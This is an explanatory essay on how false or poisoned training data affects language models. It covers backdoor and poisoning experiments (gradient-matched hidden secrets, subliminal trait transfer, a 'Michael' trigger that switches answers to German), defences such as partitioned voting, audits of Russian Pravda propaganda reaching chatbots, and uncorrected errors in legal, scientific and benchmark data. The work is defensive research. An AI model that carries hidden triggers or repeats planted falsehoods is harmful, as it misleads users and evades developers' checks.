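The next experiment used the same models in a guessing game. A program with a fixed rule tried to find the capital among eight cities by asking the model questions like "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements, but it also made other mistakes. With Gemma 2 9B, its accuracy fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, and choices of the false capital accounted for less than half of that drop.

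Even when a model answered a direct question correctly, its decisions could still be damaged. After a smaller dose of 500 statements, the smallest model still ranked the true capital first in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the program's choice changed from the true capital to the planted one. When Tian and Rizoiu then trained the models on true statements, the models gave the right answers again, but the decisions based on those answers did not fully recover. A developer who finds a false document after training therefore may not be able to undo the damage just by adding a correction.

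### When every document passes a fact-check

A developer who could check every document would still need to check more than its names and numbers. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which said that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. In the police statement, 183 was the number of people who faced legal action over the fires. Police had charged 24 people with lighting fires deliberately. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of the models' 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson.

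A careful fact-checker would catch that post, but indirect poisoning is harder to detect because the training data doesn't contain what the model learns. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models to complete a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the data.

Their method relies on how training works. Each text changes the model's parameters slightly, in a direction that mathematicians call a gradient. The researchers computed the gradient g_secret that the secret text would have produced. They then searched for a set of other texts whose combined gradient pointed the same way, by maximising

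cos(g_secret, g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n),

where g_1 to g_n are the gradients of the n substitute texts. The cosine is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. A model that trains on the substitutes changes in roughly the way it would have changed if it had read the secret.

In one set of tests, each secret was a prompt of 256 random tokens with a one-token response. The researchers made 64 substitute texts for each secret, none of which shared a run of tokens with it, and repeated them until they made up 0.003% of the training data. They then trained a new model from scratch and checked whether the response was among its 20 most likely continuations of the prompt. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model that had never seen the poison would pass this test about once in 2,500 tries. With enough response tokens, the researchers could show that a model had trained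 on their data, with less than a one in 10^55 chance of a false accusation.

Bouaziz and colleagues developed this method so that the owner of a dataset could prove that somebody had used it. The secrets were random tokens rather than lies about vaccines, and the largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. The substitute texts also look like strings of unrelated words, so a filter that checks for readable prose might remove them. A fact-checker would find no errors in them because they make no claims.

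Lists of numbers also contain no false claims about the world, but training on them can pass on another model's habits. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", then trained a student model on the numbers. The student sometimes took on the obsession and gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

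Somebody could read every line of that training set and find no mention of a cat, so an accurate record of where the data came from is more useful here than an expert reading of it. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally passed only between models built from the same starting model. A developer whose records show which model produced a batch of numbers can refuse batches from a teacher with an unwanted trait, or use them only to train a student from a different family.

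Researchers still disagree about how widely the effect occurs. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. If that is right, the risk is lower for developers who train all the parameters. But some of the most reliable demonstrations used GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's paid service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them.

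### Tracing and testing a source

A developer who found one of the 2,000 vaccine articles could use records of origin to remove everything else from the same website. Developers can also use these records to decide where to look first. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset that Alber and colleagues studied came from web sources that nobody moderates. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where strangers can post without an account. They also suggest comparing successive copies of a page and treating newly added comments as riskier. These rules would discard some accurate comments, but they don't require anyone to judge each claim.

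In 2017, Baracaldo and colleagues at IBM tested for poisoned data by grouping training data by origin, training a model with and without each group, and comparing the results on data they trusted. Suppose a hospital network trains a model on X-rays from five clinics, and the model diagnoses 90% of a trusted set of test cases correctly. Leaving out clinic C's X-rays raises that to 94%, while leaving out any one of the other clinics' lowers it to 88%. The hospital network should drop clinic C's X-rays, or at least find out what went wrong there. Records of where the X-rays came from make this comparison possible, but somebody still has to know the correct diagnoses for the test cases.

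The method takes six training runs for five clinics, but it would take 10,001 for 10,000 websites. No developer of a large language model could afford that many, so in practice each group would have to contain many websites.

The test can also miss poison that comes from two places. If two websites each supplied 250 of the gibberish documents from the 2025 experiment, removing either site would leave 250, which is still enough for the backdoor, so the test would not detect either one. The test cases also have to include the behaviour that the poison causes, because a backdoor has no visible effect without its trigger, and the poisoned medical models scored as well as clean ones on the standard exams.

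*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows that training a small model on the suspect source alone, which would take less compute, can give badly misleading results. The attack aimed to make a student model answer in German only when the user is called Michael. An altered model continued number sequences for prompts from "Michael", and the original model did the same for prompts with other names or none. A student trained on 5,000 of the Michael examples alone never answered in German, and even 20 times as many produced at most 4% German answers. When the Michael examples made up 30% of a mixture of 30,000, the student answered in German 58.7% of the time.

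The clean examples probably helped the student learn what was special about Michael. A developer who tested the poisoned batch by itself would have declared it safe. Baracaldo's approach of removing one source from the full mixture is better here, but the tester would still have to think to ask a question as Michael.

Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of training data as part of an agent's security. But they doubt anyone can guarantee clean data, so they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before it runs them. Like the medical knowledge graph, this check catches harm at the output, whatever the training data contained.

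### A vote among models trained on separate data

Developers can also defend against poisoned documents without finding them, using a method called Deep Partition Aggregation that Levine and Feizi described in 2021. The developer divides the training documents into separate groups, trains one model on each group and lets the models vote on the answer. Each document belongs to only one group, so a poisoned document can corrupt only one model and change only one vote.

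Suppose 101 models vote on the capital of Australia. Canberra gets 70 votes, Sydney 25 and Melbourne 6. The most that one poisoned document can do is move a vote from Canberra to Sydney, which reduces Canberra's lead of 45 by two. After 22 such documents Canberra would still win by 48 to 47, but a 23rd could give Sydney the majority over Canberra. In general, no set of r added documents can change the winner if

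r = ⌊(n_1 − n_2 − 1) / 2⌋,

where n_1 is the winner's votes, n_2 is the runner-up's, and the brackets mean rounding down. Subtracting 1 allows for a rule that gives ties to the runner-up. Here r is (70 − 25 − 1)/2, which is 22.

The guarantee also covers poison that was in the data from the start. If no more than 22 of the documents are poisoned, models trained without them would have chosen Canberra too. This holds however cleverly the attacker wrote the documents, including in indirect poisoning, where reading them doesn't reveal the poison.

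The developer can use a hash of each document to choose its group, since the choice must depend on that document alone. If the developer instead cut an alphabetical list into 101 equal parts, one extra document near the top could push others across the boundaries and affect many models. Even with hashing, an attacker who alters an existing document may change two votes, since the new version can land in a different group from the old one.

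The guarantee protects an answer against 250 poisoned documents only if that answer wins by at least 501 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models. The 13-billion-parameter model in the 2025 study trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 501 models would leave each with about 519 million, which is enough for a model with 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Models that small write poor English and store very few facts. Voting also works much better for questions with short answers than for requests for a page of medical advice.

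The calculation also doesn't use any facts about Australia. If most of the documents had named Sydney, and the vote had been 70 for Sydney and 25 for Canberra, Sydney would have had the same guarantee, and adding 22 accurate documents about Canberra couldn't have changed the answer. The calculation guarantees only that the answer is stable, and a false answer can be very stable if enough of the data repeats it.

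Good records of origin can make the vote more useful. If the developer hashes the name of the website instead of the document, all of a site's pages go to the same model, and the limit of 22 then applies to websites. An attacker who put all 2,000 vaccine articles on one site could change only one vote. But an attacker with 23 websites in different groups, or with comments on 23 sites owned by others, could still change the result.

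## The Pravda network and the value of knowing a source

An attacker who wanted to corrupt many models in such a vote would need many websites, and one pro-Russian operation has about 150. Researchers call it the Pravda network because many of its web addresses contain "pravda", the Russian word for truth. The Russian newspapers of that name are not involved. Investigators have identified the company that runs the network, so a developer who finds one of its articles can usually tell where it came from. Many of the articles are false, and popular chatbots have cited them as sources.

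### How the network republishes claims

The French government agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) described at least 193 sites that produced no original content. The sites covered local news in Russia and Ukraine until the day after Russia's full-scale invasion. They then turned to the occupied parts of Ukraine, and later to Western countries that supported Ukraine. VIGINUM traced them to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and its founder in 2025, according to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

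The sites appear to run automatically. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) explains that they copy and translate material from Russian news outlets, social media and Telegram channels. An article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster that the EU has blocked, can therefore reach a reader in Paris through a web address the EU hasn't blocked.

The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated in February 2025 that the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year. The yearly figure is a projection from a sample, though later accounts often give it as a count for 2024. It is probably too low, because the sample left out some of the busiest sites.

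Hardly anyone reads the Pravda network's sites. One English-language site had an average of 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project suspects that the network is aimed at AI systems, flooding the web with claims so that large language models (LLMs) will repeat them. It calls this tactic "LLM grooming." The tiny audience fits that theory, but it would also fit a cheap automated operation meant to get around sanctions.

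### Two audits with very different results

The best-known test is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about the claim, the "leading" prompt was a request for details that treated the claim as true, and the "malign" prompt was an attempt to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and did neither in 18.22%.

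Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a similar test on 22 April and found far fewer false answers (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). They asked four chatbots the same 13 questions in Britain and Switzerland, four times in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support a false claim.

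Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the false story. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and requested a yes or no answer. Answering no to that is easier than rejecting the premise of the first question.

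Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three covered well-known claims that journalists had widely debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The remaining five covered details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts and for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters. Both complaints are fair. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign, accounting for 150 answers, and 151 answers across all prompts repeated a falsehood. The Truth Social result shows that chatbots also failed on other prompts, but we can't tell how often without a breakdown by prompt style. The complaint that NewsGuard confused repeating a claim with flagging it is only partly right. NewsGuard counted an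 answer as a debunk if it identified the claim as misinformation, but as a failure if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be careful.

The timing may also have helped the second group of chatbots. By late April, NewsGuard had published a widely cited report identifying five of the claims as false, so a web search could find a correction.

The two audits agree much more closely on how often chatbots linked to the network. NewsGuard found links to the network's false stories in 56 of 450 answers, about 12%, compared with 8% in the later study. Searches turned up Pravda articles in both tests.

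### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If a chatbot searches for a secret laboratory that no serious newspaper has written about, the only pages it finds may be those published by the people who invented the story. All 34 citations appeared in answers to the narrow questions or those adapted from NewsGuard, and none in answers about the three well-known claims.

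A data void can only be part of the explanation. Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations and Grok the other six. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the network despite the same gaps, so how a chatbot selects its sources also matters. Gemini still gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, which must have come from other websites or its training, or been made up.

A data void does not rule out manipulation either. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. That is reasonable evidence about what its operators intend, but a network that copies everything will fill data voids even if its operators don't intend it to.

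The audits of 2026 also suggest that coverage matters a great deal. In July, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The questions covered 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, asking about each once neutrally and once as if it were true. The test used no malign prompts. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries above those results did worse than the links.

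*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reports much worse results from questions chosen because reliable coverage was missing. GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims such as Russia's capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which had not happened. About 70% of each model's answers repeated the claim. That figure includes careful answers, such as one in which Claude attributed the report to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Asked about Volnoye eight times, Mistral gave answers ranging from "no evidence" to a flat yes.

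The British think tank Demos studied a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human rights group. Euronews (2026) reported that the researchers took 50 narratives from ten of its articles. Miller (2026), who co-wrote the Demos report, reported in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of 3,000 answers from five models served the operation's purpose, and another 30.9% discussed its claims without warning that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate.

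| Audit | How the researchers chose the questions | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, asked neutrally, as if true, and with hostile intent | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, some on well-known claims and some on obscure ones | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 recent claims from three countries, asked neutrally and as if true | 180 | About 75% debunked the claim |
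| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, often with a caveat |

These percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary user encounters propaganda, because the researchers deliberately asked about known falsehoods. Google raised this objection to NPR's test, saying such questions are rare.

### Search results or training data

False text can reach a chatbot's answer because the model learned it in training or because the chatbot fetched it from the web after the user asked. A company can block a website from its chatbot's searches, but text the model has already learned is much harder to remove.

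The evidence mostly suggests that chatbots found the Pravda network's articles through web search rather than learning them in training. In NewsGuard's audit, published on 6 March 2025, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February. A model could hardly have learned the article in training by then. The stories in NPR's test were also recent, and all six chatbots had web access.

More broadly, NewsGuard (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) linked the rise to chatbots gaining web access and declining fewer questions. The audits can't separate the effects of these two changes. The rate had fallen to just over 28% by January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

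The evidence that the network influences models through training is weaker. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl for the network's main English-language site. It found only 37 pages in November 2024, so the archive probably contributed little to the answers NewsGuard collected a few months later. By November 2025 there were about 40,000 pages.

That is 0.002% of a single monthly crawl of two billion pages, and a smaller share of a training set that combines many crawls. The vaccine experiment described earlier found a small effect at 0.001%, so a share this small could still do harm. But DFRLab goes beyond its evidence when it says the pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers.

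DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ended in December 2023, so it couldn't test whether the model had memorised Pravda articles and tested older propaganda instead. Given the first sentence of a January 2023 RT article about American "biolabs" in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce text from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Clearly, a model doesn't memorise a text just because it is in the archive. A raw model that can recite an article also won't necessarily assert its claims when a user asks a question.

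Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots may do much better on these questions if their training data include fact-checking articles.

### Judging a source

Even if TigerWeb signed every article, a developer would still need to know how often its articles were accurate, which someone has to find out by comparing them with events. NewsGuard did this when it identified 207 provably false claims on the network and gave it a trust score of 7.5 out of 100. A developer needs a record like this to assign a known source a degree of confidence, like the 90% assumed for the source in the first section.

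Once a developer accepts that judgement, acting on it is fairly easy. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. They lost very little by excluding the network, because it only copies and translates, and any accurate report it carries should exist elsewhere. They also filtered the remaining Russian-language text by topic, since most of it comes from sources subject to Russian law.

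Some companies don't act on what they know about a source. A Reporters Without Borders investigation, covered in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), found that most chatbots still gave users content from sanctioned Russian state media. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers cited Pravda without supporting its claims. Only one of them identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, even though VIGINUM had exposed the network over a year earlier.

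Other sources are harder to judge. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that "state-aligned propaganda" appeared in 57% of the chatbot answers it examined. The most common sources included Pravda and China Daily, but also the Turkish news agency Anadolu and the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera. Al Jazeera does a lot of original reporting, so a developer who excluded it would lose much accurate news about the Middle East.

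### When the claim moves to another site

A judgement about a website also stops being useful when the site's claims appear elsewhere. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, found that the Pravda network had expanded significantly within weeks of VIGINUM's report. NewsGuard calls blocking the Pravda network's addresses a game of "whack-a-mole". Blocking articles by hash would fail, as it would with Poison Fountain's documents, because every translation is a new file with a different hash.

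Claims can also move to sites that nobody would block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as references. The Decoder reported that in March 2025 Copilot stopped quoting the network directly and instead began citing its posts on VK, a Russian social network. The date is doubtful because Copilot was still citing Pravda sites on 22 April. Still, the switch shows how a blocked source can return through another site.

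GDI tested blocking by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to show that blocking has no effect on accuracy, but the results don't show a large benefit.

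A larger dataset helps explain why. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to read 2,183 search results in nine languages and mark those that supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the supporting results, because mainstream outlets carried such material too. Language models that read the text did better, but the best scored only 0.73 on a scale where 1 means finding every supporting page with no false alarms. Smaller models often mistook a page about a narrative for one that endorsed it.

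Some of these errors are about authenticity, and better provenance could prevent them. When NPR's testers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. A pro-Russian network had spread a video that imitated Le Point, and checking the magazine's own articles would have exposed the fake.

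The Truth Social story is different because real news outlets repeated it. ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, noted that some Ukrainian media had also reported the ban. A developer with good reason to trust those outlets on most subjects would still have collected a false claim from them. To find the error, someone had to ask Truth Social and Ukrainian officials, who said the app had never been available in the country.

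## Retracted papers and wrong labels that stay in the data

A news outlet that falls for a story like the Truth Social ban can correct its article the next day, but the correction doesn't reach the copies that other people have already made, or the datasets and models built from those copies. A hash check won't reveal the problem, because the outdated copy still matches its original hash.

The French version of a 2002 EU directive on the working hours of lorry drivers and other road transport workers told employers to keep records for "at least one year", but the correct period was two years. The EU corrects such mistakes by issuing a separate notice, called a corrigendum, and leaves the original publication unchanged. A developer who downloads the directive as first published gets an exact copy of an official text with the wrong number in it. The corrected text's hash would not match the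 original's.

### Corrected errors in training sets

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found the one-year rule in EurlexResources, a public collection of EU law for training language models. Of the 2,082 corrections that could be checked, 1,989 (95.5%) had not reached the collection, mainly because it holds laws as first published. A search of 337,204 of its documents found no corrigenda.

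Many of the errors are trivial, but in a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable category, and without it the count falls to 20.

The errors have also spread to other websites. Gracia found at least 124 of 1,764 corrected errors in large collections of web pages, 113 of them on pages outside the EU's own sites. The collections also contained mistakes from internet technical standards. One standard gives the code for a certain kind of network message as 51, when it should be 53. Sixty such errors appeared in pages that crawlers had copied over a month after someone reported the mistake. The corrected wording appeared in later pages for only two of the 60. However, the count of 60 falls to two when time is measured from each correction's last update instead of the first report.

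A journal that finds a serious problem in a published paper can retract, or withdraw, it, but the paper usually stays online with a notice. Gracia compared 38,422 retracted papers with peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimated that about 12,200 of them were in it. For 79% of those, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction, although the journals had issued all the notices before December 2022.

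A retracted paper may still be accurate. Of the retraction notices for these papers, 27% cited errors or unreliable results and 7% cited fabricated or falsified data, but 11% cited plagiarism and 10% cited duplicate publication, neither of which makes a result false. Removing every retracted paper would therefore discard some true claims, though a developer would lose little, since plagiarised and duplicated results exist elsewhere.

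### Asking models about retracted papers

For *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari, Katsirea and colleagues collected 217 papers that had received a lot of attention online and that journals had retracted or that had prompted other serious concerns. They asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to rate the quality of each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores.

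The researchers never asked the model whether a journal had retracted the paper. Thelwall explained in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, "that's not what a user would do". This makes the test realistic, but it doesn't show whether the model had learned about the retractions and didn't mention them.

In a second study, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 of these papers, all retracted before October 2023, and asked directly whether each had been retracted. The models had no web access. GPT OSS 120B answered yes for 29 papers (18%), Gemma 3 27B for 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B for 19 (12%). All three models answered no for 125 of the papers. Even the correct answers often included an invented reason or the wrong journal.

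These were famous retractions, so the models probably do worse on obscure ones. But the test may understate what the models had learned. In many wrong answers, the only reason given was that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that the models were searching the text they were given. They did much better when that text contained the answer. Three papers in a comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models identified them as retracted in eight of nine tries.

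A model's own judgment of a paper can't easily replace a retraction notice. Thelwall also had the models check ordinary published papers for clear errors of method. Gemma 3 flagged errors in at least 96% of the papers from every journal, and GPT OSS did so in over 90% of the papers from five of the eight journals. A spot check found that some of these "errors" were minor and others weren't errors at all. Discarding every paper a model flagged would leave almost nothing to train on.

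Gracia's tests of EU law also found that models need a label. Five models answered 59 questions about serious errors that had been corrected, without seeing the documents. Of the 295 answers, 57% gave neither the original wording nor the corrected one. Among the answers that gave one of the two, 45% gave the erroneous original. Only one answer stated that the model did not know.

Gracia then showed the same models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance, and the four larger models usually picked whichever version came second. When each passage had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the corrigendum, those four models were right at least 99% of the time. This test was easy because the label practically gives the answer, but it does show that the larger models can use a labeled correction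 when they are shown one.

None of this proves that the wrong answers came from the training sets Gracia examined. He found that a model trained on a larger legal collection that includes EurlexResources was no more likely to prefer the errors than the model it was built from. The finding about missing corrigenda is the safest because anyone can repeat the search. The study's other results are less certain because one AI model, Claude, did nearly all the reading and judging, several accuracy checks failed, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells tools in this area.

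### Wrong answers in standard tests

The errors so far were in text that models learn from. Researchers also use fixed sets of questions and answers, called benchmarks, to measure how good a model is. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses a point.

In 2021 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used image, text and sound datasets. They used software to find examples where a trained model confidently disagreed with the label, then paid people online to check them. The checkers found that about half of these labels were wrong. The researchers estimated that on average at least 3.3% of all the test labels were wrong, and at least 6% in the image dataset ImageNet. They also found that bigger models were sometimes better at reproducing the wrong labels, so correcting the labels could change which model scored best.

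Tests of language models have similar problems. Gema and colleagues had experts recheck 100 questions in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. If every error were a wrong answer in the key, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%. The best models already score over 90%, so a further gain on the original test could mean that a model has learned the test's wrong answers.

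Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), made by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, was supposed to be a harder benchmark. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes its 2,500 questions as having solutions that are "unambiguous and easily verifiable". HLE's makers offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted only questions that leading models had failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which then went to human reviewers.

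Keeping only the questions that models get wrong also selects for errors in the answer key. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have the wrong answer in the key. If models solve 80% of the other 950, the filter keeps the remaining 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because a model that answers one correctly doesn't match the key. The share of questions with wrong answers in the key rises from 5% to about 21%, and the reviewers have to find them.

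The reviewers apparently missed many errors. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for science, had experts and an AI system compare HLE's chemistry and biology answers with published research. It found that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, which adds that the reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. Scale AI later did its own check and put the figure at 18%.

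*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit and covers the whole exam. It combined reviews by outside experts, repeated attempts by several AI models and a final decision by experts at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company where the researchers work. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the 1,143 needed a fix only to the explanation, not the answer.

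Their test results allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 scored 33.35% on the original text-only questions and 43.3% on the corrected set, a gain of 9.95 points. On just the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the problem or the answer, it gained 38.04 points. If its scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 26% of the total (9.95 divided by 38.04). The figures for four of the other six models also give 26%.

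One correction by Zhai and colleagues concerns speculative decoding, a method in which one model drafts text quickly and another accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the second model accepts a word if both models are identical. The original answer was "less than always", because computer chips introduce tiny rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always", which is correct under the algorithm's mathematical definition. The original answer is defensible for a real machine, so whether some answers count as errors depends on how one reads the question.

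The audit may also have favoured the models. Zhai and colleagues used AI attempts to help find suspicious questions, so the audit was more likely to catch a wrong answer that models disagreed with than one they shared. This would raise the models' scores on the corrected set. Experts made the final decisions, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Why corrected versions don't replace the originals

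MMLU-Redux, FutureHouse's vetted questions and HLE-Verified exist alongside the original tests. Some developers report scores on MMLU-Redux, but researchers have good reason to keep using an old test, because they can't otherwise compare a new model with last year's. HLE's makers invited corrections after its release, and the version they published in *Nature* in January 2026 still has 2,500 public questions. Zhai and colleagues released their revisions the following month as a separate dataset. A hash can show exactly which version of a test someone used, so that nobody compares scores from different versions.

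People also build new tests out of old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, reappear unchanged in later benchmarks. Sometimes one mistake is repeated in many automatically generated variants. Correcting GSM8K would not correct the later benchmarks, because each has its own file and hash. Their makers would have to find out about the correction and apply it themselves.

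### Recording a correction beside the error

Supporters of ledgers have a good answer to much of this, because an append-only log can record corrections as well as mistakes. Accountants correct a wrong entry by adding a second one that reverses it, so the books show both the mistake and when somebody fixed it. The EU could correct its directive the same way, by adding a signed entry that identifies the French text by its hash and changes one year to two. Nobody could later pretend that the text had always been right, or that the correction had come earlier than it did. The security agencies' advice to keep an append-only record of changes to data follows the same logic.

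Gracia's study is an example of such a log working well. Before each step, he wrote down what he planned to measure and what he expected, and he put a hash of the plan on the Bitcoin blockchain. He also published the failed checks and wrong predictions. For three steps, the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the only evidence that the plan came first is his own logs. Readers can use the timestamps to see where the evidence about the order of events is weaker, but they still have to judge the measurements themselves.

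A correction on a ledger helps only if the people and programs using the data check for it. Scientific publishing has kept something like an append-only record for decades, adding a retraction notice next to the paper. Gracia checked 397 papers retracted at least two years earlier in OpenAlex, a public index of research. The index correctly marked 392 of them as retracted, but 212 of the 397 had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of those citations may have been criticisms, but none of the 24 that Gracia could confirm mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

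Training programs check for corrections only if a developer adds that step. This would be fairly easy for scientific papers, since Crossref, which registers papers, distributes a public list of retractions. A developer could match the list against the training data before every run and drop or label any retracted papers. The official EU law website already links each directive to its corrections and to a consolidated version that includes them. Gracia recommends storing such links with every document.

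The copies are much harder to correct. A developer can use the hash in a ledger entry to find exact copies of the faulty directive's file, but not a law firm's web page that quotes the one-year rule. The developer would have to search for the passage itself, and for translations and paraphrases of it.

Adding the correction to the training text may not be enough either. If nine pages give a figure of one year and one page gives two, and nothing else distinguishes them, the model scores best in training by giving "one" a 90% probability. A clear label might help the model learn which version applies, as it did in Gracia's prompts, but he didn't test labels in training data. Until someone tests this, replacing the wrong text before training is safer than leaving both versions in.

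### Retraining and unlearning

Adding an entry to the ledger after training does not change the model's parameters. Retraining the model from scratch without the retracted paper certainly removes the paper's influence, but it takes as much compute as the original training run. Researchers have looked for methods that need less compute, called machine unlearning.

In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data into groups and training a separate model on each, as in the voting defence against poisoned documents. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. With 100 equal groups, this takes about 1% of the computing needed for a full run. But a hundred documents scattered at random would fall into about 63 of the groups, and the 12,200 retracted papers in peS2o would almost certainly reach all of them, so every model would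 need retraining. Another drawback, shared with the voting defence, is that each model learns from only a small part of the data.

Other methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material. They need far less computation, but they may hide the material without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several such methods that also try to protect the model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of what they should have forgotten. When the researchers stored the parameters with fewer digits, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

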